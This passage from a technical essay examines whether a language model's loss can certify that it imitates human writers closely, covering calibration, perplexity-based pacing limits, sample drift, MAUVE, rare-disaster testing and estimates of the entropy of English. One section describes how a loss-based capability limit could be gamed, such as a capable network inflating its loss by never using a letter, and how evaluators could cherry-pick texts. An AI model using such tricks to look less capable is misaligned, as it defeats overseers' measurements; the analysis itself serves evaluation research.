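loss = average entropy of the network = entropy of the person + information in the context that the network fails to use

The check can't separate the last two terms. A miscalibrated network can also pass it if its overconfidence in some contexts cancels its underconfidence in others.

Scheibner and colleagues compared the loss and average entropy of four networks. For three of them, the two agreed closely at long contexts. The fourth, Qwen3 8B, had systematically lower entropy than loss, so it was overconfident on average, though its loss was close to that of the other networks. They note that a match could mean that a network is very close to the true distribution, but that there are other explanations.

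Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested calibration more directly by trying to correct the network's probabilities. The correction uses only those probabilities, not the text, so it can't add information from the context. One version makes all predictions more or less confident by the same rule, and the most flexible one is a small neural network. The researchers fit each correction on some documents and measured how much it lowered the loss on others. Any real reduction is another lower bound on the forward KL, since the original network's loss must exceed the entropy by at least that much.

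The reductions were small. For their own small networks, which predict text one byte at a time, the reductions were below 1% of the estimated forward KL, and for 45 public networks they were below 0.34% of the loss. The public networks included the base version of Qwen3 8B, whose loss fell by less than 0.0002 bits per byte. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Scheibner and colleagues' result, because the text was different and the versions of the network may have been too. A visible mismatch can also add little to the loss, since the loss that a simple confidence correction removes shrinks roughly with the square of the mismatch.

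Small reductions don't prove that the remaining calibration error is small, because a better correction might remove more. Even these reductions are large compared with an epsilon of 0.01 nats. For Qwen2.5-72B, the neural-network correction reduced the loss by 0.000116 bits per byte, with a 95% interval of 0.000059 to 0.000171. Over 2,250 bytes, that is about 0.18 nats, or 18 times epsilon.

The comparison with DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base on the same documents showed that the same network is at least 138 nats from the writers. The calibration error that the correction found is therefore less than 1/700 of the divergence. The network is nearly calibrated, as far as these corrections can detect, but still very far from the people it imitates.

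### Loss as a yardstick for limits on AI

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using loss to compare AI developers and to help set shared safety standards. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) expresses loss as *perplexity*, which is e raised to the loss per token in nats. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and wouldn't cross a limit until they could better understand and monitor AI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up.

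OpenAI published losses for 13 of its models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. The entropy of a fixed text cancels when losses are compared, so a real fall in loss means a real fall in forward KL, but it doesn't show how much KL is left. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki lists an unknown floor among the proposal's difficulties.

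Differences in measurement can also look like differences between models. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) warned that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If the total loss on a reply is 1,280 nats, the loss per token is 2.56 nats when the reply is split into 500 tokens and 1.97 when it is split into 650. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) raised a similar concern about OpenAI's series, which may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz added that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

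Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but argues that a limit based on it would be easy to game, because changes to the training set-or test format can change the measured loss. Kaplan also points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. A low pretraining loss is therefore no evidence that the finished assistant still behaves like the people in its training data.

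Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of gaming, in which a network could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. If it gave that letter almost no probability, its loss on ordinary text could be as high as its developer wanted.

A developer trying to stay under a capability limit would want the loss to look high, while someone trying to show that an imitator is close to a person would want it to look low. The latter could test the imitator on predictable form letters or on text that overlaps with its training data. They could also leave strong rivals out of the comparison to avoid a high lower bound on its distance from the person. An independent evaluator should choose both the text and the rivals.

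## What good loss can hide: generated output and rare actions

Held-out loss scores a network only on text that people wrote, so a network can have an excellent loss and still generate mostly useless replies.

### Noise for 4.6 nats

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, give an example that combines two models. One is good and the other produces random noise. The combined model uses the good one for 1% of its samples and the noise for the other 99%:

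combined(x) = 0.01 × good(x) + 0.99 × noise(x)

The combined model gives any text at least a hundredth of the probability that the good model gives it, so its loss is higher by at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, however long the text is. On a reply with a loss of 1,280 nats, that is at most 0.36%. On the August 2026 web pages, the best network's loss was 15 nats lower than the runner-up's over 2,250 bytes, so it would still have come first if it had been mixed with noise in this way.

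The penalty is small because human text quickly shows which of the two models applies. Suppose the noise consists of random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Before the first token, the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of noise. A human token with a surprise of 2.56 nats under the good model is about 3,900 times as likely under that model as under the noise, so one such token shifts the odds to about 39 to 1 in favour of the good model. Nearly all of the 4.6 nats falls on that first token, and the combined model predicts the rest of the person's reply almost as well as the good model would. When the combined model writes a reply itself, it usually starts with a random token and continues with noise.

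An epsilon of 0.01 nats per reply would rule this model out, since 4.6 nats is 460 times that limit, but measuring held-out loss alone wouldn't detect the excess.

A model can also produce good samples and have a bad loss. A program that recites stored human stories produces flawless stories, but it gives zero probability to any new story, so its held-out loss is infinite. Theis and colleagues conclude that loss and the visual quality of samples are "largely independent" for image models. They mention an earlier study that found a correlation, but it used small image patches and models that were all trained by minimising KL. Language models are also trained that way in pretraining, so although the noise example shows what is possible with a good loss, it may be far from what training usually produces.

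### Drift in free-running text

Evaluators measure loss on text that a person wrote, whereas a network generating text has to continue its own output. One odd word can put it in a context unlike anything in its training data, where it is more likely to produce another.

We can check for this without knowing the person's entropy by comparing the average of −ln q over the network's own replies with the average over human replies. For a perfect imitator, the two are equal. A network can pass the earlier calibration check and still fail this one, because the earlier check used contexts that people wrote.

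*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found a large mismatch between human text and text generated by the networks of the time. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text, but the corresponding figure for its own long texts was 61.2, a difference of 0.95 nats per step.

The drift persists in larger models. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) tested four families of base models with up to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia passages, Reddit stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. As the text went on, the models' loss on the human-written continuations stayed level or fell slightly, while the entropy of their own text kept rising.

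Increasing model size helped little with ordinary text. In the two newer families, the mismatch shrank roughly as the number of parameters to the power −0.13, so going from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters only about halves it. For code, the exponent was about −0.35, so the same increase cuts the mismatch by more than 80%.

Cao and colleagues suggest that networks drift after producing something they saw only once in training. Ordinary text has so many rare words and ideas that more data keeps adding new ones, whereas code has fewer. Their simplified model of this process predicts exponents close to the measured ones, but three datasets are weak evidence for it. The networks are also old by late-2026 standards, and current ones may drift less.

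A mismatch also gives a lower bound on divergence. A lemma by Braverman and colleagues implies that

forward KL ≥ gap² / (2σ²)

The gap here is the difference in average total surprise between human replies and the network's replies. σ is the largest standard deviation of a reply's total surprise under the network and certain reweighted versions of it. If σ is 100 nats, a gap of 20 nats per reply, or 0.04 per token, implies a forward KL of at least 0.02 nats, twice the epsilon. About 3,000 human replies and 3,000 generated ones would be enough to estimate the gap to within 5 nats. This test can easily refute a claim that the network is close to the humans, but it can't confirm one, because two very different distributions can have the same average surprise.

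Even a network that met epsilon could drift somewhat. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) restates Braverman and colleagues' worst-case bound on the mismatch for a network with a small forward KL. With a forward KL of 0.00002 nats per token, 500-token replies and a vocabulary of 50,000, the bound is about 1.5 nats per token, more than half of the typical loss.

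### The distribution that people actually use

Developers rarely deploy a base model as is. They change how it chooses tokens and usually train it further, and either step gives a new distribution with its own loss.

The simplest change is to lower the *temperature*. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. A T below 1 makes likely tokens more likely. At a temperature of 0.7, a perfect imitator of the person who answers "yes", "no" and "maybe" with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 gives those answers with probabilities of 0.574, 0.213 and 0.213. Its forward KL for a single choice rises from zero to 0.011 nats, which is more than the allowance for a whole reply. Over 500 such choices, the total is 5.5 nats.

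*Truncated sampling* removes unlikely tokens. Nucleus sampling, for example, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to some threshold, such as 0.95. If the person has a 1% chance of choosing an excluded token at each step, over 99% of their 500-token replies contain at least one, and the truncated network could never write those replies. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) points out that truncation is therefore likely to make the forward KL infinite, even though the text usually reads better.

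Further training can move the distribution much more. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the best possible policy has a simple form, which Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, restate:

new(y) ∝ base(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

R is the reward for reply y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and one reply earns a reward 1 higher than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Two replies with equal rewards keep their old odds relative to each other. Nicolicioiu and colleagues show that self-distillation, in which a network learns from a copy of itself that has been given a correct answer, need not preserve these odds. It favours answers that resemble the ones given to the copy, so common answers can become more likely at the expense of rarer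 ones that are equally correct.

Cao and colleagues found that lower temperatures and instruction tuning, which trains a network to follow requests, both reduced the entropy of generated text and raised the loss on human text. In the largest models, instruction tuning pushed the entropy below the loss. Coherent output from an instruction-tuned assistant therefore doesn't show that it still imitates people as closely as its base model did.

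Weaker evidence also suggests that deployed models are too predictable. In *Entropy in Large Language Models*, Scharringhausen (2026) estimated an entropy of 0.57 to 0.62 bits per word for essays by 18 models, against 0.72 for written American English. The estimates used contexts of at most six symbols, and there was too little data even for those. At the highest temperature, some estimates were below zero, which is impossible.

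Whether a network's output varies too much or too little can also depend on the task. In *What Comes Next?*, Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023) compared several samples from each network with several human responses to the same input. The samples varied more than the human responses in stories and conversation, and less in translation and text simplification. Common sampling methods made only a limited difference.

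An evaluator should therefore score the finished network with the settings it will use in deployment. If it uses truncated sampling, the loss will probably be infinite. If it writes private reasoning before each reply, the probability of the reply is a sum over every possible chain of reasoning, which nobody can calculate exactly.

### Comparing samples in both directions

Another approach compares generated text with human text directly. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) argues that a single score can't distinguish different ways a model fails, and proposes two scores. *Precision* is roughly the share of the model's output that could have come from the real source, and *recall* is the share of the real source's output that the model could produce. The model that emits noise 99% of the time has low precision and full recall, while the program that recites stored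 stories has high precision and low recall.

Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, apply a similar idea to text. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect about 5,000 human texts and 5,000 generated ones.
2. Use a language model to turn each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that reflects its content and style.
3. Sort all the embeddings into 500 clusters of similar texts, and work out what share of each source's texts falls into each cluster. Call the human shares P and the network's shares Q.
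4. Mix the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and calculate KL(Q‖R) and KL(P‖R). The first is large if the network writes things people don't, and the second if people write things the network doesn't. Both are finite because R includes every cluster that either source uses.
5. Convert each KL to exp(−5 × KL), plot the pair as a point, and repeat for all λ between 0 and 1. The points form a curve, and the MAUVE score is the area under it. Identical distributions score 1.

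With three clusters, P might be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and Q might be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. When λ is one half, the two divergences are 0.028 and 0.024 nats, which gives the point (0.87, 0.89).

MAUVE ranks systems well. For the largest GPT-2 model, always choosing the most likely token scored 0.02, plain sampling 0.88 and nucleus sampling 0.94. Across eight combinations of model and sampling method, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.95 with human judgements of how human-like the text was. But nucleus sampling scored highest even though its forward KL is probably infinite, so a high MAUVE score is not evidence of a small KL.

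Clustering is the reason the two can disagree. Pimentel and colleagues write the divergence between the full texts as a sum:

KL(texts) = KL(clusters) + KL(texts within each cluster)

MAUVE ignores the second term, so the divergence between clusters is only a lower bound on the divergence between texts. To see what this misses, Pimentel and colleagues removed every "a", "an" and "the" from a set of human articles. The altered articles scored closer to normal human writing than GPT-2's output did on the cluster-based measures, even though anyone could tell them from normal articles by searching for the word "the".

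Chance differences between samples also matter. Even if both sets of 5,000 texts came from the same people, the KL between their cluster shares would average about 0.1 nats, ten times epsilon. More samples reduce this error but can't restore the term that clustering discards. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) gives a bound on the error that is roughly proportional to the square root of the number of clusters divided by the number of samples.

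### Rare actions

A disaster that occurs in one reply in 10,000 would probably not appear among 5,000 generated replies. If it did, it would be one text in a cluster of ordinary ones. The most direct way to look for such disasters is to generate many replies and check each one.

Suppose N independent replies contain none. If the true rate were r, the chance of this would be (1 − r)^N. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

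r = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the exact formula for small drug trials in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, and warn against inferring that a treatment is harmless because a few patients had no bad effects. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety specialists use the approximation, known as the *rule of three*, to put an upper bound on the rate of side effects that never appeared in trials.

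The last column below gives the time a person would need to write the same number of replies, at ten minutes each.

| Replies without a disaster | Highest rate at 95% confidence | Time for a person to write them |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 50 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 hours |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 500,000 hours |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 500 million hours |

The network that copies a person perfectly except for one disaster in 10,000 replies would show no disasters in 90% of 1,000-reply tests, but would cause about 100 over a million replies in deployment. A test of 30,000 replies would find at least one disaster 95% of the time, and is far more practical than looking for the flaw in the loss.

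The test needs a reliable way to recognise a disaster, and it doesn't cover kinds of harm nobody thought to look for. It can also miss rare triggers. If one letter in a million sets off a disaster, 30,000 typical letters will probably not include one.

An evaluator can sometimes use the network's probabilities to study rare replies without waiting for them to appear by chance. *Importance sampling* draws replies from an altered network that produces the rare behaviour more often, then corrects for the alteration. If the altered network makes a one-in-a-million reply 100,000 times as likely, that reply appears in about a tenth of the samples, and each appearance counts as 1/100,000 of a reply.

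Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, used this method to find unusually hard-to-read text from a small network trained on children's stories. They estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling could detect with a similar number of tokens. One text repeated "ru" more than 50 times, which no person would write, but the network gave it a high probability. The method works best when some score rises gradually as a reply gets closer to the rare behaviour, but a sudden disaster may have no such score.

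Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study rare prompts instead in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful answer, then extrapolate from the ten riskiest prompts to the riskiest one in a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. The method is useful for finding problems before release, but it assumes that the trend among the test prompts continues, and a rare trigger absent from the test could break that trend.

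These methods all estimate how often the network takes a given action. An imitation guarantee compares that rate with the person's, which is much harder to measure. Showing with 95% confidence that the person causes disasters in fewer than one reply in a million would take 3 million replies without a disaster, or about 250 years of full-time writing.

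## Estimating the entropy of human language by guessing, betting and compression

The person is also harder to measure than the network when the comparison uses average loss. Subtracting the entropy of someone's writing from a network's loss on it would give the forward KL. Researchers have been estimating the entropy of English since 1951, usually in bits per character. One bit per character comes to about 1,560 nats over a 2,250-character reply, so an estimate would have to be accurate to about 0.000006 bits per character to help with a limit of 0.01 nats.

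### Shannon's guessing game

The oldest method is a guessing game from Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). The player sees a passage up to some point and guesses the next character, which can be any of the 26 letters or a space. The player keeps guessing until correct, and the experimenter records the number of guesses. In one sample of 102 characters, the player got 79 right on the first guess.

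The guess counts contain all the information in the text. Imagine that the player has an identical twin who would make exactly the same guesses. Given only the list of counts, the twin could reconstruct the passage by taking the first guess wherever the count is 1, the second wherever it is 2, and so on. The text therefore can't be more unpredictable than the counts. If a share qᵢ of the characters takes i guesses, then

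entropy per character ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

This holds for any player, however bad. Shannon also derived a lower bound:

entropy per character ≥ Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i

The two bounds differ because the guess counts don't measure how confident the player was. Suppose a perfect player needs one guess for 75% of characters and two for the other 25%. If half of the characters are certain and the other half are coin tosses, the entropy is 0.5 bits per character, the lower bound. If every character is a choice between two options with probabilities of 75% and 25%, the entropy is 0.81 bits, the upper bound.

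Shannon's best-known figures come from 100 passages of *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography. Seeing the preceding 100 characters, the player guessed the next character on the first try 80 times and on the second 7 times, and never needed more than 14 guesses. Shannon smoothed these counts before putting them into the formulas, and reported 0.6 and 1.3 bits. Mahoney, a computer scientist, used the raw counts and got 0.65 and 1.24.

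Showing that a network is close to a person requires the lower bound, because the forward KL is at most the loss minus any lower bound on the entropy. But Shannon proved the lower bound only for an ideal player, who always guesses characters in order of their true probability. Suppose a text follows a rule that makes every character certain, and a player who misses the rule needs one guess half the time and two guesses the other half. The formula gives a lower bound of 1 bit per character, although the entropy is zero. Shannon knew the proof didn't cover human players, but thought from rough calculations that the slack in the formula more than made up for their mistakes. Checking that would require the true probabilities.

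Even if Shannon's lower bound of 0.6 bits per character is right, it is too loose to show that a network is close to the writer. A network with a loss of 1.3 bits per character could still be 0.7 bits per character from the writer, or about 1,090 nats per reply. His bound also applies only to a context of 100 characters. On the August 2026 web pages, where networks could use up to about 1,000 tokens of context, the lowest loss was 0.334 nats (0.48 bits) per byte, which is below Shannon's bound.

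### Bets instead of guesses

Cover and King (1978), in *A convergent gambling estimate of the entropy of English*, asked players to bet, which does reveal their confidence. Before each character, the player divides all their capital among the 27 possibilities, and then gets back 27 times the stake on the correct one. A player who put a share b(x) of the capital on the correct character x now has 27 × b(x) times as much as before. If the player starts with a capital of 1 and has Sₙ after n bets, the estimate is

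log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ Sₙ

This equals the average of −log₂ b(x), the player's held-out loss. Like a network's loss, it gives only an upper bound on the entropy.

In one of the experiments, 12 players bet on 75 characters from the Jefferson biography. *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019) reports that the estimates from individual players' bets ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character. *The Puzzling Entropy Rate of Human Languages* (Dębowski, 2018) reports that combining the bets gave 1.25 bits, a rate at which the capital grows about elevenfold with each character. Mahoney thinks such figures are too high because people tend to bet too much on unlikely outcomes.

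### The guessing game with 683 players

Ren and colleagues also tried betting, but most of their players gave up because setting odds on 27 characters at every step was too much work. The researchers went back to guessing and recruited 683 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They collected 172,954 predictions on 225 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Shannon had used 100 predictions for each context length, apparently all from Shannon's spouse.

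The upper bound fell as players saw more of the sentence, and its lowest value was 1.407 bits, at the 70th character. To estimate where it would end up with unlimited context, Ren and colleagues fitted the curve

A n^(β−1) + h

where n is the position in the sentence and h is the limit. The best fit had a β of 0.484 and an h of 1.39 bits. Another curve fitted about equally well and gave 1.35.

With so much data, they could also check how reliable the older experiments were. They repeatedly drew 100 sessions at random, and 90% of the estimates fell between 1.12 and 1.47 bits. These estimates averaged 1.34 bits, compared with 1.41 for draws of 1,000 sessions. Small samples give low estimates because they miss some of the rare characters that take many guesses. Shannon's 1.3 may therefore be too low for the player who produced it, and isn't a safe upper bound.

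Ren and colleagues based their final estimate, 1.22 bits, on the 1,000 sessions with the fewest guesses per character. They reasoned that entropy concerns the best possible prediction, so careless players shouldn't count. But selecting sessions by their results also favours lucky guesses, easy sentences and players who looked up the answer, and the researchers couldn't prevent such cheating. Using only the best sessions instead of all of them changes the estimate by about 270 nats per reply.

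### Every code length is an upper bound

A compression program turns a text into a string of bits from which it can recover the text exactly. If the text x takes ℓ(x) bits, we can treat 2^(−ℓ(x)) as the probability that the program assigns to it. For any code that can be decoded without ambiguity, these probabilities sum to at most one. A compressor is therefore a kind of predictor, and its average code length can't be lower than the entropy, for the same reason that a network's loss can't. Conversely, a method called arithmetic coding can use any language model to compress a text to within two bits of the model's total loss on it.

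In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992) replaced human players with a model that predicted each word from the two before it, using statistics from 583 million words. On the Brown Corpus, a collection of prose printed in 1961, the model's loss was 1.75 bits per character, while the standard Unix compression program needed 4.43. They warned that even limiting the model's predictions to the characters that occur in the test text would lower the loss, and the result would no longer be an upper bound on the entropy of English.

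They presented the figure as a challenge and expected others to beat it. The table lists some losses measured since 1951. The last column scales each loss to the length of a reply.

| Predictor | Text | Bits per character | Nats over 2,250 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player guessing (1951) | Biography | 1.3 | 2,030 |
| Several players betting together (1978) | The same biography | 1.25 | 1,950 |
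| Three-word model (1992) | Prose from 1961 | 1.75 | 2,730 |
| Transformer-XL, a neural network (2019) | Wikipedia | 1.08 | 1,680 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base (2026) | Web pages from August 2026 | 0.48 | 750 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the texts, alphabets and context lengths differ. The type of text can matter more than a decade of progress. *Data Compression and Entropy Estimates by Non-sequential Recursive Pair Substitution* (Grassberger, 2002) reports about 1.82 bits for books from Project Gutenberg, which is higher than Brown and colleagues' figure. Still, better prediction and longer contexts have lowered the estimates a lot overall, and the figures don't show where the fall will stop.

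Takahira, Tanaka-Ishii and Dębowski (2016), in *Entropy Rate Estimates for Natural Language*, compressed 20 collections of text in six languages, the largest 7.8 gigabytes. Their program predicts each character from what followed the same few characters earlier in the text. It starts with no knowledge of the language, so its code length per character falls as it reads more. To estimate where the decline would stop, they extended the trend to an infinite amount of text.

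The estimate depended on which curve was fitted. For the *Wall Street Journal*, the curve that Ren and colleagues later used gave 1.32 bits, and a new one gave 1.06. The new curve fitted better, and gave 1.134 bits across all the English texts. The two *Journal* estimates come from the same measurements, yet they differ by about 400 nats per reply, which is 40,000 times the 0.01 nats allowed. Unlike a measured code length, a value extrapolated from a fitted curve is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the entropy.

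DeepSeek's 0.48 bits is less than half the supposed limit of 1.134. Web pages may be easier to predict than newspapers, but the compressor could also look back at most 32 characters. Extending its curve estimates the best that kind of program could do, which a better kind of predictor can beat.

### Contexts of 10,000 characters

Language models can use far more context than a player or a simple compressor. Scheibner and colleagues ran four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, three of them public and one they had trained themselves. At 100 characters of context, the models' losses were within Shannon's bounds. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the four had almost identical losses on the web text collection C4, and all four were still improving at the longest contexts, around 10,000 characters.

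Loss on Wikipedia articles showed the same slow decline, but loss on poems was much higher and seemed to level off. The researchers say they can't tell whether this comes from the poems themselves or from how much similar text the models were trained on.

The agreement between the models is weak evidence that they had all nearly reached the entropy, because they have the same basic design and learned from similar text, so they probably share many errors. In the model that Scheibner and colleagues trained, loss at short contexts soon settled, but loss at long contexts was still falling slowly late in training. Part of the long-context loss was therefore divergence rather than entropy, at least until then.

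Some of the long-range structure is certainly in the text. The researchers counted pairs of characters in C4, without using a language model, and found weak correlations across thousands of characters. But loss can also fall with more context because a model that learned little about a subject in training can learn about it from the context. Its divergence may then shrink while the entropy stays the same.

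### Could the entropy per character fall to zero?

In 1990, the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg replotted Shannon's figures, which Shannon had read as a curve levelling off, on logarithmic axes and saw a straight line. He concluded that the total entropy of a text grows only as the square root of its length. If so, a text four times as long holds twice as much information, and the entropy per character falls towards zero as texts get longer.

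If the entropy were 1.3 bits per character after 100 characters and fell as the inverse square root of the context length, as Hilberg thought, it would be 0.13 bits after 10,000. That is about 200 nats over 2,250 characters. The losses Scheibner and colleagues measured fell much more slowly, but this doesn't refute Hilberg, because loss is only an upper bound on entropy. People's writing could still be as predictable as he thought, given a good enough predictor, and in that case most of the loss at long contexts would be divergence.

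The amount of repetition in texts is one reason to take the idea seriously. In a simple random source, the length of the longest string that occurs twice in the first n characters grows in proportion to log n. Dębowski found that in English, French and German texts it grows roughly as the cube of log n. Dębowski also proved that with growth this fast, a related measure, the conditional Rényi entropy per character, must fall to zero. But that measure is never larger than the ordinary entropy, so the ordinary entropy per character could still be positive.

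The main reason to doubt Hilberg is that people keep writing new things. If a writer adds one bit of unpredictable information every 1,000 characters, the entropy per character can never fall below 0.001 bits. A rate of zero would mean that a reader with enough of a text could predict almost everything in the rest of it, which Dębowski calls dubious. Takahira and colleagues concluded that the rate is positive from their compression curves, which flattened slightly at the largest sizes. They admit that they can't completely exclude zero, and their curves have the same weakness as the language models' losses, because the compression rate can level off while the entropy per character keeps falling.

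Many researchers now prefer a weaker version, with a steady part and a part that grows ever more slowly:

total entropy of n characters ≈ h n + A n^β

Here β is between 0 and 1, and h may be positive. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) uses this form and calls the original conjecture too strong. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) points out that Hilberg based his β of 0.5 on "meager evidence" from contexts of up to 100 characters. Compressing much larger collections of text gives a β of about 0.8.

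A toy model that Dębowski calls the Santa Fe process shows where the two parts could come from. Each statement in the text picks a topic at random, with some topics much more common than others, and gives a yes-or-no fact about it. The facts never change, so a fact adds one bit the first time it appears and nothing after that. As the text goes on, more of the topics have already appeared, so the facts add fewer bits per statement. The choice of topic stays just as unpredictable, which keeps h above zero.

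*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (De Giuli, 2026) gets a similar slow decline from randomly generated grammars. A good match between such a theory and language models' code lengths can't show that the code lengths are close to the entropy, because the comparison already assumes they are. The question remains open, according to *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026). Answering it wouldn't settle how close a network is to a person, because a reply has a finite length and the weaker law leaves h, A and β to be estimated.

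### An estimate from the structure of stories

Zhong and colleagues took a different approach to the entropy. They used a language model to split each story into a few coherent chunks, then split each chunk again, and so on down to single tokens or small groups of them. This produced a tree with the whole story at the top. They compared these trees with a mathematical model that randomly splits text into at most K chunks at each level, with all placements of the divisions equally likely.

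For K = 4, the random model's calculated entropy is about 2.5 nats per token, close to the Llama model's loss of 2.56 on the same Reddit stories. The agreement was similar for three other kinds of text, with K = 2 for children's stories written by AI, K = 3 for children's stories written by people and K = 6 for modern poetry.

They chose K to match the sizes of the chunks, not the loss, and their earlier work on human memory had already suggested 4 for ordinary stories. This makes the agreement more interesting than a fitted curve would be. But K can only be a whole number, and their formula gives about 1.1 nats per token for K = 2, so each step between 2 and 4 adds around 0.7 nats per token, or 350 nats over a 500-token reply. Agreement to within 0.06 nats per token is therefore partly luck, and even that difference comes to 30 nats over a reply of that length.

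Trees could in principle provide the missing lower bound. If a fixed procedure turns each text into one tree, the trees can't have more entropy than the texts. A proof that real trees have an entropy of 2.5 nats per token would therefore show that the Llama model is within 0.06 nats per token of the writers. However, 2.5 is the entropy of the random model, which matches real trees only in the distribution of chunk sizes. Real stories might follow patterns that make their trees much more predictable. Zhong and colleagues also scored the real trees with the random model, but this gives a cross-entropy, which is another upper bound.

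The two measurements are also not fully independent, since language models produced both the trees and the losses. The main problem is that the tree estimate agrees with the loss of one particular network. If a better network brought the loss on these stories down to 2.2 nats per token, the entropy could be at most 2.2, and the agreement at 2.5 would have been a coincidence or a shared error. Zhong and colleagues warn that the trees may reflect the model that made them. They see the match as evidence that the structure of a text accounts for much of its unpredictability, which is a weaker claim than saying the loss can go no lower.

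### The missing lower bound

A *certificate* of closeness is an upper bound on a network's divergence from a person, computed from data under stated assumptions. It requires a lower bound on the person's entropy:

forward KL ≤ loss − lower bound on entropy

Guessing, betting, compression and language models all give good upper bounds on entropy, but this inequality needs a lower bound. Shannon's formula is the only method here that gives one above zero, and it requires an ideal guesser. If we had such a guesser and could read its probabilities, we could compare the network with it directly, without the formula.

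Better predictors can't provide a lower bound, because each one only lowers the upper bound. A later section covers a proof that single samples of human behaviour can't provide a useful lower bound without further assumptions. One such assumption is that loss falls regularly as networks grow. Dębowski derives a law of this kind from the weaker version of Hilberg's conjecture, in which the loss falls towards the entropy per character, h.

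## Estimating the floor by extrapolating loss curves

Language models' loss falls smoothly as they get larger and train on more text, but each increase helps less than the one before. The loss seems to be approaching a minimum. If that minimum is the entropy of the text, researchers can estimate the entropy by extrapolating from models whose loss is still well above it.

The usual formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

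N is the number of parameters in the network and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss caused by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss caused by limited training data. Both terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, leaving E, the *irreducible loss* or *floor*. Researchers train many networks with different N and D, then find the five constants that best match the measured losses. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known fit in 2022. According to *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026), Hoffmann and colleagues took E to be the entropy of natural text.

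Suppose data is unlimited, and three networks, each ten times larger than the last, have losses of 3.00, 2.50 and 2.20 nats per token. The second improvement is 60% of the first. Under the formula this ratio stays constant, so all further improvements add up to 0.45 and the floor is 1.75. If the third loss were 2.21, the ratio would be 58% and the floor 1.81. An error of 0.01 in one measurement therefore moves the floor by 0.06 nats per token, or 30 nats over a 500-token reply.

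### Two floors from the same runs

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 networks, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of these runs from the positions and colours of points in a published chart, and fitted the same formula again for the research group Epoch AI. The two results are:

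Hoffmann and colleagues: L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

Epoch AI: L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The new E has a standard error of 0.03, which gives a 95% interval of about 1.76 to 1.88. The old value is well outside it.

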